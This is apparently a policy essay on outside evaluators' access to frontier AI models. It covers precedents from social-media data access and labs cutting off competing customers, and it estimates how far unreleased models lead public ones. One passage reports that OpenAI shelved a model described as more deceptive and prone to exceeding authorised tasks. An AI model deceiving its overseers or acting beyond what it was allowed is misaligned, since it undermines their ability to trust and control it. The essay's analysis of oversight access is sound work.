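Labs have a further source of power that these studies barely cover. Amazon takes a percentage of each sale, from 6% for computers to 45% for Kindle accessories, and Zhu and Liu note that it usually sets the rate for a whole category. A lab sets the price of a model that may provide most of the functions of a competitor's product. It can also make that product redundant without launching a separate product, by training a model that does the job unaided. Apple's built-in features are the closest precedent, but Leyden's evidence that they have larger effects than separate apps comes mainly from the doubtful price data.

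Measuring the effect of a lab's launch would require a different design from Leyden's, which could use Android apps for comparison because Apple's features do not run on Android phones. Claude Code competes with other coding tools whatever model they use, so its launch would also affect tools built on OpenAI's models. A researcher could compare coding tools with, say, translation tools built on the same model, but demand for the two might have grown at different rates anyway. The comparison of photography and entertainment apps has the same weakness.

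## What happened when social media platforms closed their data to researchers

Social media researchers are a closer precedent for safety evaluators than Amazon's sellers or Apple's developers. For about a decade, academics, journalists and campaigners used data from Facebook and Twitter to study false news, political advertising and the platforms' conduct. Much of their access depended on the companies' goodwill, and the companies withdrew a lot of that access between 2021 and 2024.

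### Three withdrawals

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded which political ads they saw and how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook did not provide equivalent information, partly because it sometimes failed to label political ads, according to The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021).

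On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages. Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. It also cited a privacy order it had agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An FTC official called this justification inaccurate, according to NYU Tandon's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and also rejected the privacy argument.

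Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, said the ban came hours after her team told Facebook they were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol (Flux, 2021). The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish Facebook's motive. Facebook left the extension running, but The Markup points out that closing the researchers' personal accounts was enough to keep them out of the research tools Facebook offered to the public. Edelson said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project's data also lost access.

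Twitter withdrew researchers' access to its data by raising the price. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced an end to free use of its API, through which academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month. Horizons' *Twitter now demands money from researchers for data access* puts the new price at over $40,000 a month. In a letter that Nieman Lab published, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research calculated that the most expensive plan offered 80% fewer tweets than researchers could get before, at about 400 times the price.

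Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Researchers, watchdog groups and journalists had widely used the tool to track how misinformation spread on Meta's platforms, Ortutay (2024) reported. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts applications only from people at "qualified academic or nonprofit institutions" (OPB, *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*, 2024), which excludes commercial newsrooms.

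Meta said it had designed the new library to meet new regulatory requirements. CrowdTangle itself had inspired the European Union's rule on access to public data, which some people called "the Crowdtangle provision", according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*. The rule did not stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle, a voluntary tool that was more generous than the law required. It may have made the closure easier, since Meta could offer a replacement built to the legal standard.

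### How much research stopped

Before Twitter's new prices took effect, researchers told the coalition they expected the change to endanger more than 250 projects and end at least 76 long-term efforts, such as public dashboards. In September 2023, the coalition surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. The survey and nearly a dozen interviews identified more than 100 studies that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed, according to the Reuters report in The Japan Times (2023). Conference notes by the media scholar Axel Bruns describe a separate survey of 168 research groups, in which about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms.

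The evidence on CrowdTangle is weaker. A coalition survey in May 2024 received only 36 responses, 32 of which reported an impact, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta had not yet closed the tool, so these answers were partly predictions too.

The coalition was campaigning against the changes, and people who had lost a project had more reason to answer its surveys. The surveys also group studies that moved to another platform with those that ended. They are good evidence that the withdrawals disrupted a lot of work, but they can't show which findings the public missed.

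Most researchers who responded to the Reuters survey also feared being sued, Dang reported. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its reports on hate speech and misinformation. A judge dismissed the case and found that X had sued to punish the organisation for criticism, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Errors in the data that Facebook supplied

Researchers who kept their access could not always rely on what they received. In 2018 Facebook promised academics a large dataset through Social Science One, a consortium meant to build trust after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. More than a year and a half later, Facebook had released only a "light" version, which Social Science One thought had very little scientific value, according to the Social Science Research Council.

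The full dataset recorded how often people viewed, clicked and shared each web link that users had posted publicly at least 100 times. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, about half of its American users, and blamed a technical error. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that academics had by then used the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had found the error by comparing the dataset with figures on popular posts that Facebook released that August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*.

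Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) had just published a study of the dataset, and in an addendum they repeated their analysis with corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%, compared with 2.5% in a representative panel of internet users. Most of the gap between the dataset and the panel therefore remained after the correction. They attribute the gap to the 100-share threshold, which fake stories pass more often because people who see them are more likely to share them publicly.

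The rule that researchers knew about distorted this figure more than the error did. But researchers could correct for the rule, while the missing users went uncorrected until Giglietto had a second source to compare. The error also made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against the idea that the company was hiding something.

### The right to data under Article 40

The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to some platform data. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Article 40 requires them to share data with researchers who study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or human rights (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined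 up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Under a rule that has applied since 2023, researchers apply to the platform itself for data that is already public, such as posts. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and ask only for what their research needs. They don't have to work at a university or live in the EU, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

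The rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Under these rules, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator vets each applicant. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants for non-public data must also belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

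If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform cannot refuse outright, but Article 40 gives it 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that providing access would create significant security vulnerabilities or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. The Irish procedure also allows mediation and a court challenge, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

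### Slow approvals and a first fine

The European Commission reported that coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026. They had still approved none by mid-September, more than ten months after the rules took effect, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which are notes on a talk by the data-access specialist Katrin Weller. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Researchers also have to guess what data a platform holds, because the catalogues platforms must publish are superficial. Regulators have good reason to be careful with the first cases, so approvals may speed up once there are precedents.

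The right to access public data has been in force for longer, and the Commission has fined one platform for violating it. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. The details are public because a committee of the US House of Representatives published the decision the following month.

X approved no researchers' applications for data before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Only three employees assessed the applications, all part-time. By default, successful applicants got 1 million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had offered. Anyone could buy the same access for $5,000 a month.

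The Commission decided that X must provide access free of charge and could not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping (using software to copy public data from web pages). Marsh and Seiling add that researchers may start scraping without asking first, though X might block them until they show that they qualify.

X then proposed a compliance plan. An advisory board of national regulators considered it insufficient, mainly because of how X planned to have its changes audited. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years for access that the law required in 2023.

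Article 40 will soon apply to a product from a frontier lab. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers will probably learn little from their right to public data, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. They might learn more by requesting non-public data, for example on how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. Article 40 probably does not cover internal models, since it concerns the risks of a service that people in the EU use.

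### Which lessons apply to AI models

Outside access to AI models also depends largely on goodwill or ordinary terms of sale, although laws written for AI models add some rights. Evaluators learned that past access guarantees little when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Relying on public sale is also risky because a lab can close a researcher's API account, just as Facebook, in the Ad Observatory case, closed the accounts that researchers needed to use its public research tools.

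A price increase like Twitter's would raise the cost of the 1,000-question test of Fable 5.2 from $88 to $35,200. Such an increase seems less likely, because it would also drive away the businesses that pay for the API. Twitter had much less to lose because it made most of its money from advertising.

The Social Science One error is a warning for evaluators who work only with what a lab gives them. If the lab accidentally supplies the wrong version of a model or an incomplete set of logs, the evaluators may have no way to notice. They can repeat some tests on the public version once a model is on sale, but with an internal model they would need to see enough of the lab's systems to check what they had received.

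A legal right that takes years to enforce would also be of limited use. In 2026, less than nine months passed between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its launch of Fable 5.2. If enforcement took as long as it did in the X case, evaluators would gain access to a model long after the lab had replaced it.

The comparison does not hold for security. A leaked table of posts can seriously harm the people in it, but someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the lab's monitoring, retrain it to remove its safeguards and use it to attack other people's computers, and the lab could not recall it. Letting researchers collect public posts before they prove that they qualify may be reasonable, but it would be reckless to give them weights on the same terms.

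This argument does not justify refusing every kind of access. An evaluator who sends requests to a model on the lab's servers never holds the weights. A version without safeguards is riskier because it could help a malicious user even if the weights stay on those servers, so a lab has good reason to vet the people who use it.

If lawmakers copied Article 40 for AI models, its exceptions for security and trade secrets could cover almost everything an evaluator would want to see in an unreleased model. Facebook's privacy concerns also sounded reasonable, but the regulator whose order it had cited disagreed. Someone other than the lab would therefore have to judge whether its objections were sound.

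## Labs' record of cutting off customers that compete with them

Business customers of frontier labs have also lost access for reasons that outsiders could not easily check. Anthropic has withdrawn or narrowed access for several competitors since mid-2025, and OpenAI gave notice to one in 2026 but later reversed its decision. Most of the disputes concern coding tools. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that in 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, was paying both labs for models while the labs made their own products more like Cursor.

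### Windsurf and its expected buyer

Windsurf made a coding tool that competed with Cursor and Claude Code. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf wanted to pay for all of it. The cut probably affected a large share of Windsurf's traffic, since *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of Claude as Windsurf's default model.

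Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision at a TechCrunch event the same week. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to spend it on customers it expected to keep. Ramzanali and Wheeler, who use the case to argue for regulation, quote only the first reason.

Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of the company. When Cognition announced the purchase, it said Windsurf again had full access to the latest Claude models.

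### Anthropic's restrictions on OpenAI, xAI and outside tools

On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that such testing was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. No OpenAI product ran on Claude, so the decision affected OpenAI's staff but not its customers.

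In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from using Claude subscriptions, without warning. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee that covers use of Claude Code. Makers of other coding tools, including the open-source OpenCode, had let people sign in with the same subscription by imitating Claude Code's requests. An Anthropic engineer said that the imitation broke the company's terms and caused faults that it had trouble diagnosing. The tools could still use Claude through the API, where customers pay per token. OpenAI, by contrast, let OpenCode's users sign in with ChatGPT subscriptions.

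Around the same time, Anthropic stopped xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude inside Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic was blocking a customer of its customer. A developer can therefore lose access to a model even if it has no contract with the lab and the company that sold it the tool has done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and later got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Contrary Research's *Cursor's $60 Billion Escape Hatch*, the arrangement gave Cursor access to SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer and a way to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose fees had cut heavily into its margins. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

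Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It cited two earlier breaches by Musk's companies: Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The xAI violation was distillation, training a model on the outputs of another.

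OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. During that time, Cursor would keep access to existing models but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost the right to cancel on those grounds.

Cursor said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its traffic. Since July, it had also offered an alternative on every plan, Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A few hours after OpenAI announced the cutoff, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Musk wrote that he "couldn't care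 less", while a co-founder of Cursor said the company was talking to OpenAI.

OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the editor Grok Build that week (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies.

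### Foreclosure and the other explanations

In 2025, Anthropic did not start by cutting off the customers whose users were most likely to move to its own application, as a lab trying to foreclose competitors would. It cut Windsurf's access to Claude, but Kaplan said he expected to work with Cursor for a long time, even though Cursor was a bigger competitor to Claude Code. Windsurf got Claude back under Cognition, whose coding agent also competes with Claude Code. The main change was that OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf.

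Anthropic may still have harmed competition. If a start-up loses access to its main model when a rival lab tries to buy it, the start-up is worth less to the rival, and other start-ups learn to avoid such offers. Unlike steering coders towards Claude Code, this protects Anthropic's position in models rather than in applications. Economic models of foreclosure cover little of this kind of harm.

Scarce capacity explains why Anthropic had to limit someone's access in June 2025, but not why it chose Windsurf. Scarcity is also compatible with foreclosure, since the integrated supplier in Hart and Tirole's model serves its own subsidiary first when capacity runs short. Evidence on how Anthropic divided its computing power between Claude Code and API customers that month would help settle the question, but only Anthropic has it.

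Foreclosure is a poor explanation for OpenAI's notice to Cursor. OpenAI has its own coding tool, Codex, but only 5% of the traffic was at stake, and those users could pick Claude or Grok from the same menu. OpenAI could therefore expect few of them to move to Codex, and had little to gain. It would also have let developers keep using its models in Cursor through their own API accounts at standard prices, which a lab intent on foreclosure would be unlikely to do. Popular AI (2026) cautions in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal account could not reproduce some of Cursor's most convenient features, so these developers would have had a worse product.

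The 5% figure understates the threat in one respect, because it covers only demand for models OpenAI had already supplied. The notice also withheld Astra, and if Astra had turned out to be much better at coding than the other models Cursor offered, more of Cursor's users might have left for Codex. But OpenAI supplied Astra after all, which makes it less likely that drawing users to Codex was its main aim.

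Fear of copying is a better explanation, and the extra protections in the December agreement support it. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything after nearly four years of working together. Outputs that developers bought through their own accounts would also still have appeared in an editor SpaceX owned, although OpenAI's ordinary terms would have bound those developers. And OpenAI has not published the new agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX gave up anything substantial. The notice may have been mainly a way to get a better contract before the right to cancel expired. Personal hostility could also have played a part, since Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May.

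Anthropic's treatment of xAI suggests that access depends on current business relations as well as fixed rules. In January, Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude in Cursor. In August, it promised Cursor more capacity. By then, SpaceX had absorbed xAI and owned Cursor, and Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX.

The subscription dispute most closely resembles foreclosure, even though Anthropic didn't refuse anyone outright. If someone on a $200 plan does work in Claude Code that would cost $800 at API prices, an independent tool has to charge at least $800 for the same work to break even. Economists call this a margin squeeze, because the supplier's prices leave an equally efficient competitor no room for profit. Anthropic's best defence is that a flat fee works only if most subscribers use far less than they are allowed, and that outside tools attract people who run agents for hours.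 But usage limits apply whichever tool a subscriber uses, and Anthropic could have tightened them for everyone. Its concern about faults is also plausible, but would be a better reason to refuse technical support than to block the tools.

### Terms against building competing models

The labs based several of these decisions on contract terms they had written. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 barred customers from reverse engineering its services or using them to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing AI model. OpenAI's terms barred using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar.

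Anthropic's wording is the broader of the two. Read literally, it covers any coding tool built on Claude, because that tool competes with Claude Code. Anthropic still sells to many companies that make such tools, so the term is a poor guide to what customers may do in practice, but it gives Anthropic grounds to cut them off when it wants to. A customer's breach of the terms is therefore weaker evidence against foreclosure than it seems. Distillation is a stronger reason for a cutoff, because a competitor that trains on a model's outputs can reproduce some of an expensive capability without paying for the research behind it.

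An independent evaluator that sends questions to a model and publishes the scores does not build a competing product, so terms of this kind should not apply to it. Testing by another lab is harder to classify, because a test that reveals a safety problem can also show the lab where its own model lags behind. When Anthropic ended OpenAI's access, it told Wired that OpenAI could still use the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but Anthropic decides what counts as benchmarking and what counts as development. Later that month, the two labs published tests of each other's models, for which each had relaxed some safeguards.

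Safety researchers might also fine-tune a small open model on Claude's answers, to build a monitor for other AI systems or to see whether bad behaviour passes from one model to another. This could count as training a competing model, depending on what "competing" means, and a university group probably won't want to argue the point with a lab's lawyers. The ban on reverse engineering is a problem for people who study how much of a model's inner structure an attacker could recover from the API. An evaluator with its own contract can negotiate exceptions, but one that relies on public sale has only the standard terms, and the lab can close the evaluator's account if they disagree about what those terms allow.

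### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, borrows from net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not favour some websites' traffic over others'. It would bar providers of foundation models (FMs), general-purpose models that others build on, from unreasonably or unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality between "similarly situated users, including the FM provider's own uses". The rule would also cover favours to companies in which the provider has a stake. Their example is Harvey, a legal-technology start-up that buys OpenAI's models and has received money from OpenAI's Startup Fund. They write that no law currently stops OpenAI from treating Harvey better than Harvey's competitors.

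The words "unreasonably" and "unjustly" allow some refusals. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may turn away terrorists and criminal groups, or slow down spammers. Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law also to bar labs from cutting off customers for competing with them in another market, and from using customers' data to copy their products.

Under such a rule, Anthropic would have struggled to justify cutting off Windsurf unless it could show that the shortage left it no fairer way to allocate capacity. OpenAI could have defended its notice to Cursor by citing the admitted breach at xAI, and a regulator would have had to decide whether a sister company's conduct was reason enough. The subscription block would probably be the hardest to defend, because Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, gets a price that outside tools cannot get.

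### The case against it

One objection is that competition already restrains the labs. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, when Anthropic had 40% and Google had 21%. A customer that loses one good model can buy another, and Cursor's easy position in August 2026 supports this view. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market with a changing leader can be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its customers for a few months, and that small leads compound when technology moves fast. Windsurf's experience partly supports their answer, because although Gemini was a real substitute, Windsurf had only days to move users who had chosen Claude.

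Enforcement would also be difficult. A lab that suspects a customer of distillation wants to cut off access immediately, because the copying can do damage while the dispute continues, but a wrongly accused start-up needs access restored just as quickly. Enforcing net neutrality involved comparing how a network carried similar packets of data, whereas a regulator of AI models would have to compare customers with different safety records, volumes and contracts during a shortage of computing power.

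Equal terms could also leave end users worse off. If Anthropic had to open its flat-rate subscription to every outside tool, it might raise the fee or abandon flat rates. Rey and Tirole's warning that uniform terms can help a supplier keep its price high also applies here, though less strongly when several labs compete.

These objections are stronger against detailed price rules than against a modest rule. A minimum notice period, with a written reason and an exception for urgent security threats, would have helped Windsurf a great deal and required nothing of OpenAI that its contract with Cursor did not already require.

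### What competition law already offers

American antitrust law would not easily protect a customer that a lab cuts off. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its customers, partly because forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest. An earlier case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), supports a narrow exception when a monopolist ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. Windsurf's offer to pay for the capacity it lost would have helped such a claim. But a plaintiff must first prove monopoly power, and a 40% market share is normally too small.

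The Digital Markets Act, the law under which the European Union made Amazon a gatekeeper, applies only to services on a fixed list. The list includes search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models. Ramzanali and Wheeler think the Act's rules for gatekeepers would suit AI labs well, but they report that the European Commission had decided by May 2026 not to extend the Act to generative AI services.

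The Act can still apply to AI inside a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must let other AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. That could help a rival assistant on a phone, but it would not require Google to sell Gemini to a maker of coding tools. ChatGPT's designation in August came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, and does not require OpenAI to supply API customers. Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers do not help customers who are cut off either, because, as Constantin observes, they protect customers who choose to leave.

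### Models that a lab never sells

The neutrality rule probably does not require a lab to sell its internal models to outsiders. Ramzanali and Rajan present neutrality as a requirement that applies when models serve third parties, and an internal model serves none. A lab could add that its own researchers, working with an unfinished model under monitoring, are not "similarly situated" to a paying customer. However, the rule mentions a provider's "own uses", and a lab that works with an internal model is certainly using it. Read broadly, the rule would require the lab to sell that model to outsiders on the same terms, which would close the model access gap almost completely.

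The rule would have more effect if a lab put an unreleased model into a product. Suppose Anthropic ran Claude Code on a model that API customers could not buy. Claude Code competes with those customers for the same users, so it would be natural to compare their access to models, and the discrimination would be obvious. Gated release is an intermediate case. Anthropic could defend selling Claude Mythos only to vetted partners as a reasonable safety measure, and a regulator would need safety expertise to judge whether the vetting was fair.

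If a lab had to share any model it used in its applications but could keep models it used only for research, it would sometimes do better to withhold a model from both its customers and its own products. Application makers would then compete with the lab on equal terms, but outside testers would have fewer models to test.

Even where the rule applied, it would entitle an evaluator to buy only what other customers can buy. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, and to its chain of thought, because OpenAI agreed to provide them. No customer could have demanded either. The rule would allow OpenAI to make such arrangements, since an evaluator and an ordinary customer are not similarly situated, but it would not require them.

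A neutrality rule could help evaluators keep the access they already have. If a lab closed an evaluator's account after a critical report but kept serving other customers who used the model in the same way, it would have to give a reason that a regulator accepted. The researchers behind the Ad Observatory had no such protection when Facebook disabled their accounts. To be of much use, the rule would have to state that safety testing does not count as competing use or forbidden reverse engineering, because otherwise the lab could cite its own terms as the reason.

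## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

The better a lab's unreleased model is than the best one on sale, the more outsiders lose by not having access to it. Labs rarely publish the difference, but several unreleased models came to light in 2026 through announcements, press reports and results that no public model had produced, and these allow a rough estimate.

### Who withheld what in 2026

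Anthropic decided to hold back Claude Mythos Preview for safety reasons and chose its partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 went to approved partners under the same programme.

Fable 5, the version meant for everyone, went on sale in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department issued an export order that required Anthropic to check for foreign nationals, and customers outside the United States lost access to the model for about three weeks. When it returned on 1 July, it ran only on American servers, at a 10% surcharge. American customers seem to have lost access for a while too. *Model access for third-parties*, from late June, describes the strongest models as unavailable to the public at any price, and one reader recalled in the replies that Fable had been available for about a day.

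The government also delayed GPT-5.6 Sol's general release, but OpenAI made its own decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Outsiders don't know whether staff kept using the shelved model.

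The earlier GPT-6 Astra is an example of what a lab can gain from a model before releasing it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, called Astra probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He said productivity had jumped so much that some products planned for mid-2027 would ship about six months early. Sottiaux is an executive praising his own product, and a lab can benefit from a delay without having delayed for that reason. OpenAI also put Astra on sale, which counts against Kantrowitz's scenario of a lab keeping its best model for its own products.

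Outsiders know of other models only by their results. On 8 September, days after Sottiaux's remark, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It credited a "next-generation model" significantly more capable than Astra. A dispute followed over how OpenAI reached the solution and who deserved the credit. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. According to the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), the mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

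Those two models may have been unfinished. A lab nearly always has a model it has trained but not yet prepared for sale, so having a strong internal model doesn't mean the lab decided to withhold it. Scarce capacity may also delay releases.

### Estimating the gap

*Model access for third-parties* gives the forum's estimate that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a lag of three to six months is about 3.5 to 7 points. GPT-6 Astra held the record with 169 points until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If the forum's estimate is right, a lab's internal model is ahead of the best public one by roughly as much as Fable 5.2 was ahead of Astra.

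The dates for Mythos Preview fit the estimate. Anthropic's staff began using it 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale and 18 weeks before Fable 5 became available again after its interruption.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, tried to measure the gap directly. He used a chart of Claude models from a METR report to compare the best internal model with the best public one for each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, or 5.4 after allowing for the time when Fable was off sale. At 14 points of progress a year, 5 points is a little over four months.

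This estimate is closer to a measurement than the forum guess, but it is still rough. Anthropic's index may not match Epoch's point for point. The chart also dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and smaller teams may have had it earlier. The estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Mythos Preview accounts for part of Brinton's average too. They also provide little evidence about OpenAI.

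### Why the same delay can mean more

With a three-month release delay, the models available to outsiders stay the same number of points behind the newest model if progress is steady, but the gap grows if progress speeds up.

Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The table applies these two rates to Epoch's trend.

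| Delay | Points at 14 a year | Points at 1.4 times that rate | Points at 1.9 times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 9.8 | 13.3 |

The figures in the last two columns are probably too high, because Epoch's trend runs to September 2026 and so already includes some of the acceleration. Faster progress also means that Brinton's result implies a shorter lead. At the highest rate in the table, a gap of 5 points corresponds to only just over two months.

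*Model access for third-parties* gives a more dramatic example, using forecasts of how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, the best model would speed it up 2.8 times, and the best model from three months earlier about 2 times. By May 2029, the figures would be 1,700 and 84. With a three-month delay in access, outsiders would therefore be 1.4 times slower than insiders in June 2028 and about 20 times slower in May 2029. These numbers come from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project and may be badly wrong. According to the essay, they probably also overstate the gap, because AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

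People who see only public models may not notice that progress is speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public scores but not the internal ones. Adding the most recent internal scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders know this because Anthropic let METR publish the scores, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

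A trend in index scores can also give a poor estimate of a particular internal model's abilities. Progress comes in jumps: in the roughly two months between Astra's general release and Fable 5.2, the record rose by 5 points, compared with the little over 2 expected from the trend. The index also averages over many kinds of task, while a lab may care mostly about a few. A research model that nobody has trained to make slides or videos could have an ordinary average score and still be far better than any public model at mathematics or AI research. The famous proofs, on the other hand, may overstate how much better internal models are. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, so part of the apparent lead may come from a much bigger budget.

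### Whether labs will keep releasing their best models

So far the delay before release has been fairly short, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects it to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, he argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a lab's own research. The lab has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model for general use. He adds that new releases may become unpopular or provoke the government once they start to replace office workers.

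Patel thinks the benefits of release are shrinking at the same time, because a lab stands to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him citing a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund. The fund estimates that about a third of all Claude usage is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. It also estimates that training, experiments and Anthropic's own use of Claude take up more than 70% of the company's computing power. These are an investor's estimates, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic already uses more of its computing power itself than it devotes to customers.

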